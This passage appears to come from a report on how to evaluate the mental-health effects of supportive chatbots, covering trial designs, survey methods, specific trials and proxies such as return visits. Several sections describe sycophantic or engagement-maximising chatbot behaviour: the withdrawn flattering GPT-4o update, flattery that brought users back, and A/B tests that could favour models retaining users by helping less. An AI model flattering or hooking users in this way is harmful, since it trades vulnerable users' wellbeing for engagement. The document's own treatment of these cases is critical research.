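The reference is often no message, and the trial's random schedule determines what people received earlier. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the estimate indicates whether using an option more or less often than the trial did would improve the outcome in a given context, so the estimate depends on that schedule. Participants in the trial by Figueroa and colleagues got a tip on about six days out of seven, and a tip sent once a month might have a different effect.

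Researchers can randomise which system produces a message, or randomise messages within a conversation. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that randomly chose which of five systems, some using language models, would produce each person's message each day, and recorded daily mood and stress. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes randomising messages at chosen points in an AI conversation, then examining how their effect varies between kinds of conversation, such as friendly and hostile ones.

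With Ines's consent, a developer could apply this whenever she mentions an evening alone. The chatbot would suggest contacting someone half the time, chosen at random, and only listen the rest of the time. Ines would get a prompt about her mood an hour later and another the next evening about whether she had spoken to a friend. The developer would have to exclude any conversation with signs of danger and always give the safest reply there.

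The choice of short-term outcome matters as much here as in preference training. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Cheng, Abraham and colleagues (2025) planned micro-randomised trials inside Wysa, a mental-health chatbot, for people with chronic pain and symptoms of depression or anxiety. Each time a person meets a set condition, such as not opening the app for 24 hours, the system randomly decides whether to respond, for example with a personal notification. The immediate outcome is engagement with the app, so a notification could count as a success without making anyone feel better. To guard against this, they included a separate control group that never gets these notifications and made a scale of depression and anxiety the main clinical outcome.

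Measuring slow effects requires a separate control group. If a participant gets two kinds of chatbot reply in the same month, researchers can't tell which kind made her more dependent on the chatbot by the end of it. Monday's reply may also still affect her on Tuesday, when she is randomly assigned the other kind.

### Missed prompts and hurried answers

People answer most prompts, at least in studies that last a week or two. Wrzus and Neubauer (2022), in *Ecological momentary assessment*, found an average response rate of 79% across 477 articles. In Bouchan and colleagues' study, the rate was 63%, and it was lower at weekends and in the evening. People were somewhat more likely to answer prompts that followed an activity than prompts at random times, which is encouraging for prompts tied to a chat.

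The number of prompts also matters. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research* found average compliance rates among adolescents and young adults of 91% for once-a-day diaries and 77% for several prompts a day. Thirteen of the 48 studies in that review dropped participants before analysis, often because they answered too rarely, so the published rates overstate compliance.

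Response rates fall gradually in longer studies. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, sent 182 surveys to each of 196 students, and the response rate fell from 89% to 70%. Surprise bonus rewards made no difference, and students answered fewer surveys in the week after they won a gift card. For a chatbot whose effects may take months to appear, a week of prompts every month or two would probably yield better data than continuous questioning.

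Missing answers distort results most when they depend on mood. Suppose half of Ines's evenings are good (mood 7) and half are bad (mood 3), so her true average is 5. If she answers 90% of prompts on good evenings and 50% on bad ones, her recorded average is about 5.6. Suppose a trial then puts the chatbot group's questions inside the app, which people open on bad evenings anyway, while the control group gets ordinary notifications. The chatbot group will record more of its bad evenings and look worse off even if the chatbot has no effect. To avoid this, both groups should get the same prompts in the same way.

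Some people who keep answering stop paying attention. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 706 adults whose response times fell by 32% within a week. Part of that drop is harmless, because people get faster with practice. But in another study, the share of answers too fast to be careful rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts.

### Whether the questions change the answers

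People often report more distress at the first few prompts than later, for no apparent reason. Stone and colleagues call this initial elevation, and it could make any chatbot look helpful in a study without a control group. It can also bias studies that compare each person with their own earlier average, because the inflated answers fall in the "before" period. A control group that answers the same prompts over the same period solves most of the problem. Researchers can also discard the early answers, as Bouchan and colleagues did with the first two days.

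Frequent questions might also change how people actually feel. Asking Ines five times a day whether she is lonely could make her brood on it or prompt her to ring someone. The evidence on mood is mostly reassuring. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* found no systematic rise or fall in mood or suicidal thoughts as people answered more prompts about them, although its before-and-after comparison included only 55 people. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* also found no such effect on mood or depressive symptoms in a week-long study, mostly of students. It notes that the studies that did find an effect lasted two to six weeks.

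In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people became clearer about what they were feeling over the course of the study, regardless of how often the researchers questioned them. A chatbot company that asked users about their feelings every day could easily mistake a similar gain for an effect of its conversations.

The most direct way to test whether repeated questions affect people is to randomise the questions. *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* (van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of a 12-week trial in which one group rates its mood, another rates how energetic it feels, and a separate questionnaire measures depression. A chatbot trial could similarly leave a random part of each group without rating prompts until the final survey.

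### Measuring without asking

Passive sensing uses phones and wearables to record location, movement, screen use and sleep without survey questions. It avoids survey fatigue and continues on days when someone ignores every prompt. It can also expose errors in self-reports, such as a teenager's inaccurate estimate of time spent on social media.

Sensors record physical signals such as steps and heartbeats, and researchers have to infer behavior from them. Bouchan and colleagues' system counted 20 minutes without a step as sitting, as long as the tracker detected a heartbeat, so it would have misclassified someone standing at a stove for that long. Because the tracker sent its data only about every 15 minutes, a question about a walk could arrive up to 17 minutes after the walk had ended.

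Inferring wellbeing from movement is a much larger step. If Ines's phone stays at home all Saturday, she may be too low to go out, ill with flu, cooking for friends, or out without it. A flat battery or a phone setting can also cause missing data, and if these gaps differ between groups, they can be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. Researchers therefore need to check sensor measures against people's own reports in the group they are studying. Passive data may then help them decide when to ask a question. For example, two days at home could trigger a prompt asking Ines how she is.

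## Clinical endpoints in trials of supportive chatbots

Sensors and daily prompts can produce thousands of data points in a clinical trial, so researchers choose in advance the primary endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. They choose the number of participants so that the trial can detect a worthwhile difference on that outcome. Secondary endpoints carry less weight, partly because there are usually many of them.

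In depression trials, the primary endpoint is often the average change on a scale such as the PHQ-9. Researchers may also count how many people reach response or remission. Response usually means that a person's score has fallen by at least half, and remission means that few or no symptoms remain (a PHQ-9 score below 5). Ines's score fell from 15 to 9, or 40%, so she would meet neither definition. A final score of 7 would have made her a responder, although a two-point difference is within measurement error. These counts are easier to interpret than averages, but they discard information. If everyone in a group improved by 40%, the group would have no responders.

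A diagnostic interview can replace or supplement the questionnaire. A trained interviewer asks about each symptom, how long it has lasted and how much it interferes with life, then decides whether the person meets the criteria for a disorder. The interviewer need not know who was given the chatbot, whereas participants do know, and their hopes can influence how they fill in a questionnaire. Interviews cost more, and the three trials whose results are reported in most detail below all measured symptoms by questionnaire.

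Trials also record adverse events, which are any unfavourable medical events that happen to a participant during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. An adverse event is serious if it leads to, for example, death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. In a chatbot trial, adverse events could include a suicide attempt or a first psychotic episode. Researchers record these events without first deciding what caused them so that they can compare how often the events happen in each group.

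### What the comparison group gets

Trial participants who are given a chatbot also get attention, something to do and a reason to expect improvement. Those on a waiting list fill in questionnaires and are told they will get the chatbot later. Some may be disappointed, and others may put off looking for help because they expect to receive it. All of this adds to the difference between the groups, along with any therapeutic effect of the chatbot's replies.

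| Comparison group | What its members get | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list or assessment only | Questionnaires, often with access to the chatbot later | The effect of the whole offer, including attention and hope |
| Usual care | Whatever treatment they would have had anyway | Whether the chatbot improves on existing care, or adds to it |
| General chatbot | Conversations with an assistant such as ChatGPT | What the therapeutic design adds |
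| Human contact | A therapist, a support group or a peer | Whether the chatbot does better or worse than people |

The choice of control group can change the apparent size of an effect even if the chatbot works equally well. If a chatbot's users improved by 0.60 SD within eight weeks, they would be 0.31 SD ahead of the average waiting list in Tong and colleagues' review, but only 0.24 SD ahead of the average control group. If the control group used another chatbot and improved just as much, the difference would be zero.

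Usual care also differs from place to place. Mexico has one psychiatrist per 100,000 people and the United States has 16, according to *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The same chatbot could therefore improve on usual care in one country but not in another.

Putting a control group on a waiting list no longer guarantees that its members go without a chatbot. Many people already use AI for emotional support, and researchers can't easily stop participants from opening ChatGPT. If ChatGPT helps the control group, the product being tested will look less effective.

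### Therabot and a waiting list

Researchers at Dartmouth built Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes a randomised trial in which 106 US adults had unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks while 104 others had no access. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder, or were at risk of one.

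The team published its results in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group, a difference of 3.50 points. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points, a difference of 3.71.

Dartmouth reports the eight-week result as a 51% reduction in depression symptoms. If the chatbot group's 7.93-point drop is 51%, its average starting score was about 15.5, and the 3.71-point difference between the groups is only 24% of that score. The waiting-list group improved by more than half as much as the chatbot group.

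The remaining difference is still considerable. Almost all of the advantage appeared in the first four weeks, when Therabot was sending prompts. Therabot then stopped sending them, although people could still start conversations, and the gap had not narrowed a month later.

Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author and head of the laboratory that developed Therabot, compared the results with those of people who have access to gold-standard cognitive therapy. But the trial had no group treated by a therapist, so his comparison relies on other trials with different participants. Users also reported a bond with Therabot similar to the one patients report with therapists, but this measures their opinion of the chatbot and can't show that it treated them as effectively as a therapist would.

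A summary for doctors by Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the trial the top evidence rating, "Excellent". The rating is reasonable if the question is whether access to Therabot was better than waiting for it. But users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, and the trial can't show whether six hours with ChatGPT or a workbook would have helped them as much.

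### A therapy chatbot and ChatGPT

Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared another product, ChatMind, with ChatGPT. ChatMind offers solution-focused therapy, in which the chatbot asks the person about a problem and what they hope for, then helps them find a small step towards that goal. The trial included 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment.

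Over three weeks, 44 people were asked to complete nine ChatMind sessions. Another 60 were asked to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, each lasting at least ten minutes, in which they treated it as a therapy chatbot and talked about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43, the control group, only filled in questionnaires and were told not to use a chatbot for psychological help. The table gives each chatbot group's difference from the control group in standard deviations. Negative values mean fewer symptoms.

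| Outcome | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (p = 0.01) | −0.44 (p = 0.02) |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS) | −0.25 (p = 0.22) | −0.12 (p = 0.53) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 (p = 0.11) | −0.27 (p = 0.22) |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | +0.12 (p = 0.53) | +0.20 (p = 0.29) |

Both chatbot groups had lower PHQ-9 scores afterwards than the untreated group, but there was no clear effect on the other three primary outcomes. One of these, the ODSIS, also measures depression, and the differences on it were at most about half as large as on the PHQ-9. Kuta treated the comparison of ChatGPT with the control group as exploratory and did not correct it for multiple testing, so the evidence for ChatGPT is weaker than its p-value of 0.02 suggests.

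PHQ-9 scores in the two chatbot groups differed by 0.19 points after adjustment, which could easily be due to chance. This doesn't establish that the chatbots work equally well. With groups of 44 and 60, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.56 SD, which is larger than the benefit of either chatbot over no treatment. To show that two treatments are equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If they chose 0.2 SD, they would need more than 400 people in each group.

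Lower use may also have reduced ChatMind's effect. In its group, 39% of participants completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group, and dropout was higher. But the research team counted ChatMind sessions from the app's records and relied on participants' weekly confirmation for ChatGPT, which probably overstated the ChatGPT group's completion rate. If people find ChatMind harder to keep using, that is a disadvantage of the product, and the intention-to-treat analysis rightly includes it.

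### A chatbot and group therapy

Few trials compare a chatbot with treatment by people. In one that did, by Anat Schoshani and colleagues, university students in psychological distress who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

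Unlike patients in individual therapy, members of a therapy group share the therapist's attention. They also meet at set times, whereas a student can open an app the evening before an exam. The result therefore doesn't show whether a student should choose the chatbot over individual therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators thought the AI best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

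Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI also used it more, and greater use was associated with improvement. However, the trial randomised access to the AI, not the strength of the bond, so the association may have arisen because students who were already getting better used the AI more and felt warmer towards it.

### Six months of access in Mexico

Most chatbot trials last only a few weeks, but Angelucci and colleagues followed 1,964 Mexican women for six months. Their trial's registration was the earlier example of the problem of having several main outcomes. They recruited women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress and low to middle incomes, mostly through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, self-assessments, guided exercises and an AI agent that uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The other half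 got access after six months.

The team combined the four scales into one mental-health index to avoid choosing among them after seeing the results. Women with access scored about 0.30 SD better on this index after one and two months and 0.25 SD better after six. Their PHQ-8 depression scores were 1.5 to 1.6 points lower. The benefits for depression and anxiety were about as large at six months as at one month, but the benefit for stress halved.

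Use of Mindsurf fell much faster than its effect. In the app group, 82% of the women used it in the first week, 36% in week 8 and 10% in week 26. Total use averaged about four hours. A company that judged the app by how many users returned would have concluded that it was failing.

Angelucci and colleagues also tested whether longer access would help. Three months into the trial, they randomly chose which women in the app group would keep full access for another three months. Those women used the app 39% more but had no detectable additional benefit. The team suggests that the early benefit lasted because women had learned useful practices early on and kept them up without the app. This explanation fits the results, but the second experiment did not test it.

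Women with the app were 5.2 percentage points more likely to have seen a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past month, an increase of about a third. If these visits had improved each extra patient's outcome by a full SD, the group average would have risen by about 0.05 SD, so the visits could account for part of the benefit but probably not most of it.

The women knew whether they had the app, so they may have reported improvement to please the researchers. Angelucci and colleagues tested this by telling a random subset the study's main hypothesis, and the estimated effects did not grow. Eagerness to please is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The test doesn't rule out hope, which can make people feel better for a while regardless of the app's content. After one week, women with the app were already 10 percentage points more likely to choose a happy emoji in weekly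 WhatsApp messages. The exercises could have helped quickly, or the women could have been pleased to be given something. Hope seems less likely to explain a difference that remained at six months, when few women still used the app.

### What changed in the plan

Anyone can check a registered trial against its earlier plans. The May 2025 version of the Mexican trial's registry entry, *Digital Mental Health* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025), lists 4,000 women and surveys at three and six weeks. The 2 November version lists about 2,000 women and surveys at 3–4 weeks, 7–8 weeks and six months.

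The four primary outcomes were the same in both versions, which is the most important point in the trial's favour. Halving the sample made the estimates less precise. Recruitment ended in May, before the team could have seen more than a few one-month answers, so they probably did not stop early because the results looked good.

The six-month survey deserves more caution. Angelucci and colleagues say that they amended their detailed plan before this survey began, but by November they could have known the one- and two-month results, and they might not have continued if those had been disappointing. The early benefit did not depend on the decision to extend the study, and the six-month result is still a randomised comparison. The team also reports that women with the app were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be working for pay, but that outcome was not in the plan, so it needs confirmation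 from another trial.

### How large the benefit is

Before the results came out, Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental-health experts to predict them. The forecasters expected an improvement of 0.13 SD at three weeks and 0.12 SD at eight weeks, less than half the improvement the trial found. They had predicted use of the app fairly well, so they apparently underestimated how much it would help the women who used it.

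The difference in depression scores was more than twice as large in the Therabot trial, at 3.5 to 3.7 points. Therabot's depressed users started with more severe symptoms, which left more room for improvement, and the app prompted them to talk. Angelucci and colleagues describe Therabot's effect as 1.5 points, similar to their own, but that figure does not match the group averages in *NEJM AI*.

A 2025 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* estimated the average effect of mental-health chatbots at 0.30 SD. Its 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, which is compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a moderate one. The Mexican trial's estimate is almost the same and much more precise, but it applies to one app and one group of women. Earlier trials were generally small and short. Angelucci and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the median study had 148 participants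 and lasted four weeks, and most studies recruited college students.

They also describe their effect as comparable to that of psychotherapy, citing estimates for psychotherapy between 0.20 and 0.60 SD. Those estimates come from trials with other kinds of patients and controls. The comparison gives someone with severe depression who can see a therapist little reason to choose an app instead. It is more relevant to a health service deciding what to offer people who would otherwise get nothing.

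### Why these trials say little about rare harms

A trial that records no suicide attempts can still be compatible with a worrying rate of them. If each user has a probability *p* of an event, the probability that none of *n* users has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers find the largest *p* for which this result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Only 106 of the 210 people in the Therabot trial had the chatbot. The rest were on a waiting list, so it couldn't have harmed them. With no events among 106 users, the true rate could be as high as 3/106, or 2.8%. Counting all 210 people would lower that limit to 1.4%.

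| Chatbot users with no event | Highest rate compatible with the result | Events per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 106 (the size of the Therabot group) | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| 210 | 1.4% | 14,000 |
| 982 (half of the Mexican sample) | 0.3% | 3,100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These limits apply only to events that a trial looked for and did not find. The Therabot study's first author, Michael Heinz, told Dartmouth that acute safety concerns and inappropriate replies did not occur "often", so some evidently did occur.

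Kuta reports no adverse events among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot. Participants filled in online questionnaires before and after the three weeks, and nobody interviewed them. Someone who had a frightening night after a conversation might not have mentioned it. Researchers usually find more harm when they ask every participant the same questions about it than when they wait for participants to report it.

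Comparing groups is even harder, because some people with depression attempt suicide whatever treatment they get. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 would do so during a trial, and that a chatbot raises the number to 7.5. With 982 people in each group, researchers would expect about five attempts in the control group and seven in the chatbot group, a difference that often arises by chance. They would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

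Common warning signs give researchers more information than rare events. Angelucci and colleagues found that the share of women with severe depression was 2.7 percentage points (27%) lower among those with access to the app than in the control group. The share with severe anxiety was 2.3 points lower. Given these results, the app is unlikely to have made large numbers of women severely ill.

The results don't rule out the possibility that the app harmed some women. The figures imply that about 100 in every 1,000 women were severely depressed without the app and 73 with it. The app might have prevented severe depression in 27 women and caused it in none, but it could equally have prevented it in 57 and caused it in 30. Each woman was in only one group, so the totals don't show how many women the app harmed. The researchers also had no access to the conversations, where they might have found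 dangerous replies.

Short follow-up also limits the evidence. The 106 Therabot users were observed for eight weeks, or about 16 person-years in total, so the trial could not have detected dependence that develops over a year of nightly conversations. People at the highest risk may also be missing, since Kuta excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to avoid distressing them. That precaution was sensible, but it means the absence of adverse events does not show that chatbot use is safe for people seeing a psychiatrist.

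Companies have begun to study safety directly. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, describe an exploratory randomised trial of a generative chatbot by Woebot Health, where all of them worked. Exploratory trials can find common problems before a wider release, but they are usually too small to find rare ones. Company staff may also have an interest in which events count as related to their product, so someone outside the company should decide this without knowing which participants were given the chatbot.

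### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression therefore needs evidence that the chatbot does so safely and effectively. A company that offers a general assistant or a relaxation app usually makes no such claim and so does not have to run a trial, even if thousands of people with depression use its product.

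In November 2025, the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed mental-health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The agenda included what evidence companies should provide before selling a device and how they should monitor it afterwards. The committee's advice is not binding on the agency.

Monitoring after release matters because a trial with a few hundred people can establish an average benefit, but detecting a harm that affects one in 10,000 requires records from tens of thousands of users. Those records usually lack a control group, so a company may learn that 20 users were admitted to hospital without knowing how many would have been admitted without using the chatbot.

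### From therapy apps to general assistants

Most people who seek comfort from AI use general assistants, but most of these trials tested products designed for mental health. These products differ from general assistants in their safeguards as well as their advice. Mindsurf's maker limits its AI agent to mental-health topics, has professionals review some conversations, and uses a separate system to detect acute distress. ChatMind directs people to helplines when it detects language about self-harm. Therabot's users had a research team ready to step in, so the trial tested the chatbot together with that supervision.

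Angelucci and colleagues randomised access to the whole Mindsurf app, including the guided exercises and mood diary, so the benefit may not have come from the chatbot. If an exercise on sleep produced most of the improvement, a developer who copied only the chatbot would get much less of it. Researchers could test whether the chatbot adds anything by giving one group the exercises alone and another the exercises with the chatbot.

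Kuta gives the most direct evidence that the benefits of therapy apps may extend to general assistants, since the ChatGPT group improved about as much on the PHQ-9 as the ChatMind group. But the advantage over people who only filled in questionnaires could come largely from attention and expectation. Luettgau and colleagues found that discussing a personal problem had no lasting advantage over a hobby chat with the same model, but they tested one conversation rather than Kuta's nine, so the two results don't contradict each other. Adding a hobby-chat group to a trial like Kuta's would show how much of the improvement depends on talking about one's troubles.

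ChatGPT also changes while keeping the same name. Kuta's participants used it between November 2024 and February 2025, mostly with GPT-4o, though it switched them automatically to a smaller model when they reached their message limit. Two months later, OpenAI released and then withdrew the sycophantic update of GPT-4o. The trial could not have tested that update, and a patient who read the results in May could not have known whether they still applied.

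Participants were also told to talk to ChatGPT three times a week for three weeks, and all of them knew when the study would end. Ines uses the same assistant for work emails, talks to it until two in the morning when she can't sleep, and has no set date to stop. A trial closer to her situation would let people use an assistant as they liked for several months, randomly vary how it responded to personal troubles, and record which model version answered.

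## Behaviour as evidence of benefit or harm

If Ines used her assistant freely for several months, its developer would have a record of every visit without asking her anything. Her phone could estimate how long she slept, and her employer would know how many days of work she missed. Visits, sleep and missed work could each serve as a behavioural proxy, something a person does that researchers take to indicate wellbeing. Automatic records don't depend on memory or on a wish to please the researcher. But researchers still have to interpret them, and most behaviours have more than one plausible explanation.

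| Source | Behaviour | If things are going well | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Fewer visits | She has solved the problem | She has given up on getting help |
| Chat logs | Use after midnight | She found support while everyone was asleep | Chatting is keeping her awake |
| Chat logs | More language of distress or reliance | She trusts the chatbot enough to be frank | She feels worse or can't cope alone |
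| Life outside the chat | More contact with friends | She is seeking company again | Her friends are worried and keep checking on her |
| Life outside the chat | Longer sleep | She is recovering from bad nights | She is depressed and can't get up |
| Life outside the chat | Fewer days off work | She has more energy | She is afraid of losing her job |
| Life outside the chat | A first visit to a therapist | She is acting on good advice | Her symptoms have become severe |
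| Records | Fewer hospital or clinic visits | Her health is better | She is avoiding care she needs |
| Records | Better school attendance (for a pupil) | School has become bearable | Her parents are forcing her to go |

Developers have chat logs for every user at almost no extra cost, but the logs cover only what people do in the app. Behaviour outside the chat is more relevant to benefit or harm, but researchers usually need a survey, phone or wearable to observe it. Hospitals, insurers and schools keep records for their own purposes. These can be accurate about visits and absences, but they miss people who are miserable and never see a doctor.

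### Why people come back

Suppose Ines wrote to the assistant about personal troubles on four nights in the first month and on 12 nights in the third. The same increase could have different causes. She may be using the assistant to prepare for hard conversations about the flat she shared with her partner. She may open it at bedtime out of habit, as other people open a news app. Or she may be sleeping worse and unable to calm down without it.

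| Further data | Benefit | Habit | Worsening distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood just before each chat | Improves over the months | Much the same as on other nights | Gets lower over the months |
| What she writes about | New problems, and what she did about earlier ones | Small talk | The same worry, night after night |
| Sleep and contact with friends | Stable or better | Little change | Worse |

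Even if these data clearly showed worsening distress, they would not show that the chatbot caused it. Ines might be writing more because she lost her job, and she might be even worse off without the chats. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some users to a few weeks without the chatbot, as in the AI deactivation trial, and compare how they fared with how users who kept it did.

Developers have treated return visits as a good sign. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The post adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. For practical tasks, short visits and regular returns can both indicate success, since someone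 can get a quick explanation of a lab result and return the next week with a tax question. But someone who comes for comfort after a break-up and recovers may have no reason to return.

A count of active days could look equally good for a user the chatbot saved and a user it harmed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the *New York Times* reported that daily and weekly return rates had become OpenAI's decisive measures of success while GPT-4o was growing popular. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* describes one loyal user, Brandon Estrella, who says that the model talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. A judge has also consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone.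 Estrella's account is self-reported, and the courts have yet to decide what part the chatbot played in the cases before them.

Early signs of harm can look like praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reporters count these emails among the first signs that something was wrong.

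Training or selecting models to bring people back could make the proxy even less informative. In the flattery experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to the model that made them less willing to apologise. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist quoted in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), compares such chatbots to social media, which he thinks also keeps people using it through addictive, personalised feedback.

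The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes a further risk. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that does better. If the company judges this by return visits, a version that helps a little less each time could win because its users have to come back. The essay does not suggest that this has already happened on any scale, since each test yields only one yes-or-no result per proposed update.

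### When a proxy can stand for an outcome

A proxy can replace an outcome in judging a chatbot only if the proxy predicts the outcome and the chatbot affects the outcome by changing the proxy. A strong correlation between the two is not enough, though it can easily seem to be.

In a hypothetical example, an app has 1,000 users. Half have settled routines, which help them feel well and keep up daily habits such as opening the app. The other half have chaotic weeks, feel worse and open it less often. The developer then makes the chatbot end each conversation on an unresolved question, and everyone starts using it on two more days a week. Each additional day of use reduces their sleep and time with friends, which lowers their wellbeing by 2 points out of 100.

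| Users | Days of use a week, before | Wellbeing, before | Days of use a week, after | Wellbeing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with settled routines | 4 | 70 | 6 | 66 |
| 500 with chaotic weeks | 2 | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Everyone | 3 | 60 | 5 | 56 |

Before the change, people who used the app on two more days a week scored 20 points higher on wellbeing. A developer who relied on this correlation would have expected two extra days of use to raise average wellbeing from 60 to 80, but it fell to 56. The developer could not have detected the mistake from the correlation afterwards either, because frequent users still score 20 points higher than the rest.

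A proxy can also mislead when raising it really does people good. In general,

effect on outcome = (change in proxy × effect of each unit of the proxy) + effect by other routes

Suppose a chatbot persuades its users to ring a friend once more each week, which raises their wellbeing by 3 points, but also keeps them up at night, which lowers it by 5. Their wellbeing falls by 2 points overall, but a developer who counted only calls would report a success.

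To test whether a behaviour, such as use, is a good proxy for an outcome, such as wellbeing, researchers need trials that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and measure both. If the versions that increase the behaviour also improve the outcome by about as much as expected, the proxy becomes more credible for similar chatbots and users. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, randomly extending women's access increased use but produced no detectable additional benefit, so use was a poor guide to wellbeing.

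A validated proxy can become invalid after the chatbot changes. The number of messages a user sends to friends might be a fair sign of closeness while the user writes them without help. If the chatbot began drafting them, the number could double without the user becoming closer to anyone.

### Emotional language in ChatGPT logs

Automated tools can analyse what people say in chat logs as well as how often they visit. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) applied such tools to more than 3 million conversations. The OpenAI members of the team did this analysis, and colleagues at MIT advised on the survey questions.

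The team built 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. If one detects any, related classifiers among the other 20 check for details, such as whether the user is upset when the chatbot is unavailable or whether the chatbot calls the user "honey". Skipping the detailed checks when the broad ones detect nothing saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content.

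Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, with heavy users who had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, but the majority of some 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English triggered most classifiers rarely or never. In the top tenth, a small number of people triggered them in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average, like an average symptom score, can therefore hide large changes in a few people, so a developer would have to look at the most affected users separately.

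The team also surveyed users through a pop-up in ChatGPT and got 4,076 responses. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority in either group said so. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence and the other broad themes. They also more often expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to the chatbot.

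This agreement suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves. Phang and colleagues go further and argue that emotional cues can be useful signals of wellbeing, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Considering ChatGPT a friend is an opinion about the chatbot that either a contented person or a very lonely one could hold. The 400 respondents had also chosen to answer a pop-up, and people who felt ashamed of their use may have closed it.

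Logs also mix the effects of a product with the reasons people chose it. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats. The randomised trial that ran alongside assigned people to voice or text and found no clear sign that speaking aloud made them more emotional, so the people in the sample who wanted emotional contact had probably chosen voice.

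Classifier errors can also make longer conversations look more emotional. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flagged message is enough to flag the conversation. A conversation of ten messages then has about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, and one of 100 messages has about a 63% chance. The platform analysis judged each conversation as a whole, but a longer transcript still gives the classifier more chances to make an error. When the team corrected for length in the trial's data, the heaviest users' rates fell somewhat, but the overall pattern remained.

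The researchers followed heavy users over time and found that most signals stayed level or became less common, but a small group of users showed them increasingly often. The declines may partly reflect regression to the mean, because people entered the heavy-use group on a day when they were unusually active. For the users whose signals increased, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the increase.

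### Replika users on Reddit

Public posts let researchers compare people before and after they take up a chatbot, and they cover more of a person's life than chat logs do. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified users of the companion app Replika by phrases such as "my Replika" in their Reddit posts. The study then collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first contribution to a Replika forum. It used three control groups: people who had posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who had posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had posted in neither kind of forum.

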